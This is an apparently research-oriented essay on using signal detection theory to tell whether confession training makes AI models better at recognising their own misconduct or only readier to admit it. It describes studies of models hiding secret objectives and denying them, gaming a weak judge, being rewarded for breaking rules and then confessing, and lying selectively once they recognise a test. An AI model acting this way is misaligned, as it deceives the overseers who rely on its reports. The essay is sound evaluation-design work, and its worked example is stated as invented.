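Agreement with a user's stated opinion needs a separate test. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had a user dispute a model's moral verdict, then asked the model either if the action was wrong or if it was acceptable. A model that gave in completely to the user would say yes to one question and no to the other.

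Before the pushback, the yes rates for the two oppositely worded questions added up to within 7 points of 100% for each of the ten models in the main analysis. When the user claimed to be certain, one model's total fell by 26 points, so the pressure had strengthened its preference for "no" as well as any tendency to give in. If a user says "I think you cheated. Did you?", a tendency to give in would make "yes" more likely, while a preference for "no" would make it less likely. Huang and Zhang warn that averaging over opposite wordings removes the preference only if it affects both equally and neither yes rate is 0% or 100%.

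Another option is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the reply. Huang found that 97.5% of such replies took a clear stance and that judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of them. This method avoids preferences for a particular word or answer position, but it does not remove a tendency to agree, and it adds the judge's own threshold.

### Limits of the margin

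Measuring margins requires access to a model's logits, which many developers of closed models don't provide, while the reversed-wording method needs only the model's answers. Repeated sampling can estimate the probability of a yes, but it is slow when the differences are small. To detect the gap between 97% and 93% in Qwen3-0.6B, a researcher would need hundreds of answers per question, since 100 answers leave a standard error of about 2 points.

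Fitting a constant requires either cases with known answers or a known base rate. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81% by placing the threshold at the median margin, but only because they knew half the conclusions were valid. An overseer rarely knows what share of an agent's work involves misconduct.

Reasoning models are harder to measure because they write at length before they answer. The final yes or no mostly repeats the conclusion they have already written, so its probability can be very high even if the reasoning is poor, as *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. The margin between yes and no just before the answer may then show little more than the answer itself.

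Measuring the margin earlier may not help much. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked how likely models were to give their final answer at each step of their reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, this probability was usually close to either its starting value or its final one. One Gemma model often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the text.

Reasoning can also change the biases. In one Claude Sonnet model, Huang found that the longest reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for position but left the preference for the word. In FLIPACT, reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-27B's threshold from +2.67 to +1.57 with almost no change in sensitivity. Since that model's high threshold was mostly a preference for "No", reasoning may have weakened that preference without making the model accept weaker evidence. Repeating the reversed questions with reasoning on would test this.

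## What training changes: willingness to confess or ability to tell

If a model confesses more often after training, its sensitivity may have risen or its criterion may have fallen, and we cannot tell which from the hit rate alone. Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied whether people can learn to detect lies.

### Training people to detect lies

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which observers watched taped interviews with suspects in mock crimes. All the suspects denied involvement, some truthfully. The observers could not reliably tell who was lying. Those trained in the Reid technique, a police method for judging deception, were less accurate than untrained observers but more confident.

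Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, compared experienced police investigators with trained and untrained students on the same task. Neither training nor experience affected discrimination, but both made people more likely to call a suspect a liar. The researchers told participants that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, which gave them no reason to favour either verdict. Other differences between investigators and students may explain part of the difference in bias. Still, if all the suspects had been guilty, this bias would have raised scores and looked like skill.

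### Teaching a model to admit its errors

*Spilling the Beans* tests whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to hidden goals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 exchanges built from the school-level questions described earlier. Half of the exchanges contain a false answer. The model learned to give these answers, including the false ones, and then to say truthfully whether each was correct. The researchers call this self-report fine-tuning.

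The researchers tested the model on four long tasks, such as booking travel or tutoring a user. In guilty cases, the system prompt also contained a hidden objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outsider, and an order to keep it secret. Clean cases had neither. Each task had 20 guilty and 20 clean transcripts, and the researchers questioned the model ten times about each transcript.

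The untrained model never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, the average F1 was 0.98, and the false-alarm rate was between 0% and 1%. If there were equal numbers of guilty and clean cases, the hit rate was about 96% to 97% and d′ was at least about 4.2.

The trained model discriminates well and did not simply learn to answer yes to everything. When asked open questions about its objective, it also correctly gave 28% to 100% of the details on the researchers' list, depending on the task, while the untrained model gave none.

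It is unclear how much of this ability is new. The untrained model's hit rate was zero, so its d′ has no finite value, and its sensitivity may already have been high. If each of the 80 guilty transcripts counts as one observation, the untrained model's true hit rate could be as high as 3.7%. For a change of threshold alone to explain the rise from 3.7% to 97%, the threshold must have moved by about 3.7 standard deviations, or more if the starting rate was lower. A shift that large is plausible because the prompt had instructed the model to deny everything.

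Several results suggest that the model had the evidence before fine-tuning. The hidden objective was written in its prompt, and the model completed that objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Fine-tuning did not significantly change this. On the factual questions, GPT-4.1 could already tell whether an answer was true with 99% accuracy. The fine-tuned model scored 96%, so the training had not improved this skill.

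Another experiment used very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same false answer. When the training labels matched the facts, the model had to disown answers it believed and endorse answers it thought false, and the effect on hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When the labels matched the model's beliefs instead, much of the effect returned, even though every label was factually wrong. This suggests that the training works by making the model more willing to report what it believes, rather than better at recognising errors.

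Another version of the model was trained only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. Adding an instruction to give a false answer, which made the errors more like the model's own, restored part of the effect. The untrained model already admitted supplied errors accurately, so training on them left little to correct.

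Obedience complicates both explanations. The secrecy order appeared only in guilty cases, so it pushed the model towards "no" only where "yes" was right. This lowers d′ even if the model can accurately detect what its prompt contains. Fine-tuning also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think this drop contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

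The model could also have used the secrecy order as a cue. A model that confessed whenever its prompt told it to keep something confidential would have scored almost perfectly on this test. Clean cases with a harmless secret, such as an unannounced product, would show whether the model was responding to the objective or to the order.

The margin test from the previous section would help decide between the explanations. Researchers would apply it to the untrained model in both guilty and clean cases:

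| AUROC of the untrained model's margin | What fine-tuning probably changed |
|---|---|
| Near 1 | Mainly the threshold |
| Near 0.5 | How well the answers separate guilty from clean cases |
| Well below 0.5 | A push towards denial in guilty cases, probably from the secrecy order |

Asking the untrained model to state a probability of having a hidden objective would be less useful, because it could lie about that too.

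### Moving the threshold on its own

Dong and colleagues show that training can move a model's threshold with little effect on its sensitivity. On their FLIPACT test of tool use, the threshold is the evidence score at which a model says yes half the time, and the slope of its yes rate against that score measures sensitivity.

They first found a direction in each model's activations that separated its own yes answers from its no answers. Adding a vector along that direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, made it readier to say yes. They then trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities on 940 questions. Other copies trained on the correct answers instead. These are the results on questions that the copies had not seen:

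| Model | Slope before | Slope, steered answers | Slope, correct answers | Threshold before | Threshold, steered answers | Threshold, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

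Training on steered answers lowered the threshold of all four models, although the change for gemma-3-12b fell just short of significance. No slope changed significantly, but a further test could confirm for only two of the models that the slope stayed the same. Mistral-24B's slope fell by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.10. The evidence from five outside benchmarks is better, because AUROC, computed from the models' answer probabilities, changed by less than 0.02 in every comparison.

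Sensitivity stayed stable partly because Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength that moved the threshold furthest while keeping sensitivity close to its original value. The experiment therefore shows that training can move the threshold with little change in sensitivity, but not that ordinary training usually does.

Training on correct answers raised the slope of every model and brought the threshold close to zero, its value under the rule. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for training on steered answers. A higher hit rate after training on labelled confessions could likewise come from both a higher slope and a shifted threshold.

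The lower threshold from one kind of training carried over to six outside benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark scored, but the gain in sensitivity from the other kind did not. On those benchmarks, sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels had similar effects.

If confession training behaves the same way, an effect that extends to tasks very unlike the training data is more likely to come from a change in willingness than in ability. This would fit *Spilling the Beans*, where training on trivia changed the answers of agents with hidden objectives. The comparison is only suggestive, since one study is about tool use and the other about secrets.

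When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording so that "no" meant using the tool, most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction, so the models had largely learned to prefer "yes". To see whether anything else had changed, they trained two models to imitate a teacher that simply favoured "yes" and tested them on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. The models trained on steered answers shifted further towards acting than these models did, but for Qwen3-8B, learning to favour "yes" produced a shift half to three quarters as large.

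### When the model has the evidence but does not use it

A model's answers can become more sensitive even if the model learns nothing new. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions (further trained as assistants) at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Many gave nearly the same answer to every text, so Laubrock calculated sensitivity (d′) from how strongly they preferred "AI" to "human".

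On identical prompts, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% CI −0.56 to −0.11). Individual results depended on the prompt, and d′ fell with all three wordings that Laubrock tried in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

The models' activations still contained the relevant information. Probes trained on them had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some were well below it. A bias towards one answer cannot produce a score below chance (see the first section).

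Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here 4.54 is the highest d′ that the test can measure:

| Model | d′ of a probe, base | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
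| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The results for the Gemma base models are less certain, because those models rarely used either of the two answer words. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to nearly everything, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 against answering "True". Moving the threshold would not have fixed either model. The Apertus model tended to score false statements as more likely to be true than true statements. Post-training corrected this ordering, using information that a probe could already read from the base model.

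"Ability to tell" therefore covers both whether the model has the evidence and whether its answers use it. Self-report fine-tuning may have changed whether GPT-4.1's answers use the evidence, if the model had fully represented its hidden objective but its answers failed to reflect it.

Laubrock suggests that post-training helps where the training data contain valid examples of the judgment. The data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and a search found none about whether a text came from a human or an AI. To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added authorship judgments on news articles:

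| Test texts | d′, no judgments added | d′, correct labels | d′, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on articles and summaries but pushed its answers on chat messages below chance. The features that mark AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing in chats. The model's answers on chats correlated with the output of a probe for AI-written news (rank correlation 0.68), so the model seems to have applied what worked for news to chats, where it was misleading. Probes could still identify who wrote the chats about as well as before.

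Confession training could go wrong in the same way. If nearly all the training examples of cheating involve edited test files, the model might learn to confess whenever it has edited a test file, even when the user asked for the edit, and to deny cheating that doesn't involve editing tests. Its hit rate would be excellent on familiar cases, but its answers about other kinds of misconduct could be worse than guessing, even though every training label was correct.

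### Training models to know what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on self-knowledge. They used each trivia question in two separate conversations, first asking the model for the answer and then asking "Do you know the answer to the following question?" A hit is a yes to the second prompt when the model's answer to the first was right, and a false alarm is a yes when that answer was wrong.

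The method makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to each, scores the results, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earns two points for a right answer it claimed to know, one point for any answer, right or wrong, that it said it did not know, and nothing for a wrong answer it claimed to know.

The published figures for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, are enough to calculate both rates. Before training, it claimed to know the answer to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the first rate was still 58%, but the second had fallen to 23%. Type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, and the criterion became stricter, moving from −0.11 to +0.26. Accuracy on the trivia questions hardly changed, so better answers do not explain the rise in d′.

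Type-2 d′ depends on the threshold, so AUROC is a useful check. Park and colleagues computed it from the probability of a yes. The last two columns convert it to the scale of d′:

| Model | Type-2 d′ before | Type-2 d′ after | AUROC before | AUROC after | d′ from AUROC, before | d′ from AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
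| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The conversion is rough because it assumes equal spreads. All three models improved on both measures, so training did more than move their thresholds. But for the 1.5B model, the gain in type-2 d′ is more than twice the gain on the graded scale. Its confidence already contained more information than its yes-or-no answers showed.

In a further test, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then trained it to say whether it knew ordinary trivia. Type-2 d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised saying whether it knew those facts. The improvement therefore does not depend on recognising familiar topics.

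Two other training methods did well on their own targets but much less well on type-2 d′. One teaches a model to refuse questions it cannot answer. It raised the method's own score from 15% to 93%, while type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The share of cases in which the model's claim to know or not know the answer matched whether it answered correctly rose from 60% to 78%. But its accuracy had dropped to 21%, so a model that always said it did not know would have matched 79% of the time.

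The other method trains a model to state accurate probabilities. It cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's expected calibration error from 80% to 8%, but type-2 d′ rose only to 0.43 and AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70. Most of the change was in the model's overall confidence.

Park and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for accurate self-reports, not for correct answers. The model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question and to deny knowing any of the answers, which made its self-reports perfectly accurate but its answers useless. With gentler training, type-2 d′ reached 0.65, but answer accuracy fell from 43% to 36%. Rewarding honest self-reports can therefore change the behaviour that the model is reporting on.

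### Rewarding confessions

In OpenAI's confession training, a judge model gives a separate reward based only on the honesty of the confession. A model that cheated on a task can keep its reward for the task and earn the second reward by admitting what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, by the method's developers (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), argues that honesty should be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. It compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

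Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. Training will favour the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but a true admission is easy to make and easy to check. If the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it. Blatant cheating should be the easiest to confess, because the model has the clearest evidence of it.

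In the experiment with a gameable reward described earlier, the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, but its confessions became more accurate. Barak and colleagues add that confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed its instructions, so it had not learned to confess every time.

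They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests unlike the training tasks. A judge recorded whether each confession admitted a particular kind of bad behaviour as a failure, mentioned it without calling it a failure, expressed uncertainty, left it out or denied it. When the behaviour had occurred, training produced many more clear admissions and fewer statements of uncertainty. When it had not occurred, training made little difference, and the model mostly denied it or left it out both before and after.

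Either better discrimination or a lower threshold for confessing could produce that pattern. A model with a d′ of 2.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a hit rate of 57%. If its threshold drops until the false-alarm rate is 3%, its hit rate rises to 73% with no change in d′. On a chart, the change in guilty cases would be obvious, but the change in clean cases would be barely visible. The five categories form a rough scale of admission, so the shares of guilty and clean cases in each would be enough to draw ROC curves for the model before and after training.

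It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest. These tests tempt the model to misbehave, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. If the untrained model's confessions were already sincere, training had no lies to correct and could instead have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly or list more possible faults. A longer list gives the judge more sentences to read as an admission, whether or not the model misbehaved.

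Barak and colleagues report that the model fails to confess more often when it is confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. This suggests that most of its remaining failures to confess come from a lack of evidence rather than reluctance. Running the same analysis on the model before confession training would show whether reluctance was ever the problem. A stronger test of honesty would use a setting where the model has been shown to lie in its confessions before that training, as GPT-4.1 did about its hidden objectives.

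### What the reward must do about false confessions

The argument that honesty is the easiest route concerns guilty cases. Whether a reward also teaches false confessions depends on what the judge does with clean ones. Let q be the probability that the model misbehaved, given the evidence it has, and suppose it earns one point whenever the judge accepts its report. Confessing earns more on average when

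q / (1 − q) > (clean: share of denials accepted − share of confessions accepted) / (guilty: share of confessions accepted − share of denials accepted)

This is the rule for the best threshold from the first section, with the judge's behaviour in place of costs and benefits. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true confessions, 50% of false denials and 70% of true denials. The model's best policy then depends on how often the judge accepts a false confession:

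| False confessions accepted | The model should confess if its chance of guilt exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 70% or more | 0% (always confess) |

A judge that accepts false confessions as readily as true denials teaches the model to confess every time. Even a careful judge can have this effect. Barak and colleagues point out that checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. A cautious judge may therefore hesitate to accept a report of no faults. If it also accepts vague admissions, such as "parts of this answer may fall short", a blanket confession becomes the model's safest choice.

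The remedy is to make false confessions checkable and to penalize them. The judge should accept an admission only if it names a specific fault that is actually there. Developers can also choose the size of the penalty. If they want the model to report anything with at least a 10% chance of being misconduct, and accept some false confessions as a result, the difference in reward between a true denial and a false confession should be one ninth of the difference between a true confession and a false denial.

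The share of guilty cases in training also affects how readily a model confesses. A model that usually misbehaves during training will learn that guilt is likely, and may then confess too readily in ordinary use. Barak and colleagues want to include confessions throughout a model's normal training instead of only in tests designed to induce misconduct. That would bring the share of guilty cases closer to the share in ordinary use, but it would also provide fewer examples of rare and serious misconduct.

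The judge in the table also creates an incentive to misbehave. A model that breaks a rule and confesses gets 0.9 points on average for its report, while a model that follows the rules and truthfully denies any fault gets only 0.7. If training lets that difference influence the original answer, the model gains by breaking a rule and then admitting it, much as Park and colleagues' model gave up answering questions so that it could truthfully say it did not know. Developers can avoid this by using the confession reward to train only the confession, or by making sure the judge accepts true denials as often as true confessions.

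## Designing an evaluation that separates the two

A small team can separate response bias from sensitivity with a few hundred short episodes and some arithmetic. For example, researchers could test a coding agent that sometimes edits files it was told not to edit, and ask it after each episode whether it had done so.

### Build guilty and clean cases together

The clean cases should look as suspicious as the guilty ones. If only the guilty cases involve edits to test files, for example, a model could score perfectly by confessing whenever it has edited one, even if it can't distinguish allowed edits from forbidden ones.

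Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in their FLIPACT test of tool use with groups of four questions. A humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier each appear in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Each tool helps in one room and does harm in the other, so neither the tool nor the room predicts the answer by itself. The coding evaluation can use the same layout:

| | Agent edits the tests | Agent edits the program |
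|---|---|---|
| **Rule: change only the program** | Guilty | Clean |
| **Rule: change only the tests** | Clean | Guilty |

With equal numbers in each cell, a model that confesses to every test edit has hit and false-alarm rates of 50% each, so its d′ is zero.

The agent should produce these episodes itself, because a model that answers questions about a supplied transcript may only be reporting what it reads. The team can run each task many times under both rules, make the forbidden edit the easier way to finish, and keep equal numbers of the four kinds of episode.

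The team must also keep every false confession. When Cooney and colleagues built the training data for their "did you lie?" probe, they discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed. That is reasonable when training a detector, but in a confession evaluation those cases are the false alarms.

### Check what the model did

Comparing files before and after an episode is enough to label whether the model edited them. Lies are harder to label because a wrong answer may reflect ignorance. *Liars' Bench* labels, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to test lie detection, count a wrong reply to a true-or-false question as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and otherwise answers that question correctly.

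*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives other explanations for apparent deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex without intending to mislead anyone. A model playing a deceptive character may only be following the fiction. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere.

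Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. An experimenter could test whether the dog means to fool its owner by seeing if it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can likewise vary a model's circumstances and see whether its false statements change as a liar's would. Each case takes a lot of work, so a small team will do better with acts that a program can verify.

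### Ask for a graded answer

The agent can answer "certainly", "probably", "probably not" or "certainly not" instead of yes or no. These four ratings give three points on the ROC curve, enough for a rough check of whether the evidence varies equally in guilty and clean cases.

If the model gives only the highest and lowest ratings, the team can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no", or ask the same question ten times and use the share of yes answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both repeated answers and next-token probabilities to reduce noise, but advises against changing the temperature for that purpose.

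### Move the threshold on purpose

The team can also test whether its measure of sensitivity stays stable when the threshold moves, for example by varying the share of cases it tells the model are guilty. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Over all 72, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction.

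Vague instructions may work less well. Cacioli told models to answer liberally or conservatively, and the models' criteria did not shift in graded steps. The conservative instruction moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The two studies used different tasks, but a stated number looks safer.

The team can build three blocks, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of cases are guilty, and state the true share in each. Hit and false-alarm rates can be compared across blocks because the first is calculated only from guilty cases and the second only from innocent ones. Every block needs a sentence stating its share, since merely adding such a sentence moved the criterion by 0.42 on average in Laubrock's study. The team could also state how bad each error is, for example that a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false confession.

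### Publish all four counts, before and after training

The team should publish the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at each threshold, before and after training. Both versions of the model need identical prompts, because the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Before comparing the two versions, it helps to run the untrained model twice and compare the results. Any difference between these runs is noise, and a change after training should be clearly larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test. It also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change, which prevents a team from treating an imprecise result as evidence of stability.

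Training may also change which rules the agent breaks, and that alone can change the hit rate. So the team should also report results for the tasks on which both versions broke the same rule.

### Forced choice

In a forced-choice test, the researchers show the model two of its own transcripts, one guilty and one clean, and ask in which one it broke the rule. A liking for "yes" cannot help, because neither answer is a yes. The model has only to compare the evidence in the two transcripts, so no threshold is involved. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, the difference between the two amounts has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

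share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. This share equals the AUROC for the same evidence, provided, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, that the model favours neither alternative beforehand.

Language models often do favour one. In Laubrock's study, one model called 89% of chat messages AI-written when the question named the two options in one order and none of them when it named them in the other. The team should therefore show every pair in both orders. Simply averaging the two scores understates sensitivity. Suppose a model is right in 95% of pairs when the guilty transcript comes first and in 45% when it comes second. The average is 70%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.74. Averaging on the z scale removes a constant preference for one position:

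d′ = [z(0.95) + z(0.45)] / √2 = 1.07

The pairs should also be fairly hard. In a forced-choice test with four options, two of Cacioli's models were right 94.5% and 97.5% of the time, which left little room to measure differences. Cacioli recommends aiming for 70% to 85% accuracy. With two options, that range corresponds to a d′ between 0.74 and 1.47.

Forced choice does not measure whether a model would confess unprompted or when asked directly. The model is told that one transcript in each pair contains a violation, so a model that denies every accusation could still get every pair right. A high forced-choice score with a low hit rate suggests that the model can recognise its violations but has a strict threshold for admitting them.

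The model could also succeed just by reading carefully. Giving the same pairs to a different model tests this. If the other model does equally well, the score isn't evidence that the first model has special knowledge of its own conduct, though comparing thresholds is still useful.

### How many cases are enough

If a model makes no false confessions in 40 clean cases, its underlying false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. A model with that rate would make no false confessions in 40 clean cases about one time in 20.

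A rate of zero also makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, so that 0 of 40 becomes 0.5 of 41, or 1.2%. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared it with a rule that replaces only rates of 0% and 100%. In simulations, the log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the other rule could underestimate or overestimate it.

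The correction does not make up for missing data, so when a model makes no false confessions, its corrected d′ still depends on the number of clean cases. If the model confesses in 28 of 40 guilty cases, the corrected d′ is 2.76 with 40 clean cases and 3.53 with 400. A team comparing two models should therefore give both the same number of clean cases. Graded answers also help. Hautus notes that they make it rare for every point on the ROC curve to involve a rate of 0% or 100%.

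For other rates, this formula gives an approximate standard error, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and n is the number of cases of each kind:

SE² = H(1 − H) / [n × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n × φ(z(F))²]

With 40 cases of each kind, a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of 1.81, with a 95% interval of about ±0.67. Narrowing this to ±0.3 would take about 200 cases of each kind. Miller tabulated how d′ varies between samples and found the standard interval quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition, so with 40 the interval is only a guide.

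The interval for the criterion is half as wide, ±0.33, so an evaluation can detect a small shift in the criterion more easily than it can rule out an equally small change in sensitivity.

These intervals assume independent cases, but a model that confesses once in a scenario is likely to do so again in that scenario. If each of 40 scenarios has five answers, and answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

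The solution is to resample by scenario. A computer draws scenarios at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates d′ using all the answers from each scenario drawn. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the d′ values form the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes a function that resamples whole groups of answers this way.

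When both versions of a model are tested on the same scenarios, each draw of a scenario should include both versions' answers. This narrows the interval for the difference if the two versions tend to do badly on the same scenarios. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for average scores, but d′ is not an average, so resampling is simpler.

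### A worked example

Suppose a team trains the coding agent to confess and tests it before and after on 200 guilty and 200 clean cases, each from a separate scenario. The agent rates how likely it is that it broke the rule, and the team counts "probably" and "certainly" as confessions. These invented results show how many cases reached each rating:

| Rating | Guilty, before | Clean, before | d′ before | Guilty, after | Clean, after | d′ after |
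|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 28 | 3 | 1.09 | 74 | 15 | 1.11 |
| "Probably" or higher | 60 | 10 | 1.12 | 120 | 39 | 1.11 |
| "Probably not" or higher | 117 | 37 | 1.11 | 169 | 92 | 1.12 |

The confession rate in guilty cases rises from 30% to 60%, but false confessions also rise, from 5% to 19.5%, and d′ hardly changes. The criterion falls from +1.08 to +0.30, so the training has made the agent more likely to confess without making it better at telling when it should.

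A forced-choice test would give about 79% correct both before and after, but balanced accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.3% and F1 from 0.44 to 0.67, which could be mistaken for a real improvement.

The next check is whether the evidence is spread equally in clean and guilty cases. Stanislaw and Todorov plot z(H) against z(F) for each threshold and fit a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence in clean cases divided by the standard deviation in guilty cases. Here the slope is about 1.0 before and after, so the spreads are about equal and d′ is a fair measure. In Cacioli's study of trivia questions, the slopes were mostly between 0.52 and 0.84.

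A slope of 0.67 would change the conclusion. The same confession rates would then mean that the distance between the centres of the two distributions had grown from 0.86 to 1.24, in standard deviations of the clean distribution. The unchanged d′ would hide a real gain in sensitivity. With unequal spreads, the team should compare AUROC or dₐ, which takes both spreads into account:

AUROC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

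The team should also be careful about claiming that sensitivity did not change. The 95% interval for the change in d′ is about ±0.44 if the two estimates are independent, or about ±0.31 if using the same scenarios gives them a correlation of 0.5. The change in the criterion, −0.78 ± 0.22, is much clearer.

If the agent had confessed in 120 guilty cases and still in only 10 clean ones, d′ would have risen from 1.12 to 1.90. The hit rate would be the same 60% as in the table, so only the clean cases distinguish the two outcomes.

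### Objections

Clean cases are hard to certify because a program can confirm that an agent left the forbidden files alone, but not that it did nothing else wrong. Labelling errors matter most for the best models. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 70% and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d′ of 2.85. If 5% of the cases labelled clean actually involve misconduct, the measured false-alarm rate rises to about 4.5% and the measured d′ falls to about 2.2.

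A narrow question reduces this problem. "Did you change a file that was off limits?" has a checkable answer, but if asked "Did you do anything wrong?", the model may truthfully confess to something the team never considered. The team should also recheck a random sample of the labels without seeing the model's answers. If it rechecks only the false confessions, it will miss the labelling errors that count in the model's favour.

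Another objection is that no single criterion is right for every use, because how bad a missed violation is relative to a false confession varies. In the worked example, suppose the agent breaks the rules in 20 of 1,000 tasks. Training raises the number of true confessions from 6 to 12 and false ones from 49 to about 191. That is an improvement only if a missed violation is more than about 24 times as bad as a false confession. The team cannot settle this for everyone, but if it publishes the counts at every threshold, users can do the calculation with their own base rate and their own weighting of the two errors.

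The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test and change its criterion. If it confesses more readily when it suspects that researchers are watching, the measured criterion is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Making guilty and clean cases look equally like a test offers some protection for d′, because a general increase in willingness to confess then raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, leaving d′ roughly unchanged. If only the guilty cases look like a test, the same suspicion raises the hit rate alone, which looks like better discrimination.

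Matching does not protect against selective lying. A model that recognises the test and denies only its real violations will have a low d′ however well it knows what it did. Cooney and colleagues list awareness of evaluation among the unsolved problems for strong claims about what a model believes. A team can put some of its cases among ordinary tasks, ask the same question after every task and compare the results with those from the obvious test. If the criterion differs, the figure from ordinary tasks is the better guide to how the model behaves in actual use. Even if the criteria agree, the model may have recognised both settings as tests.
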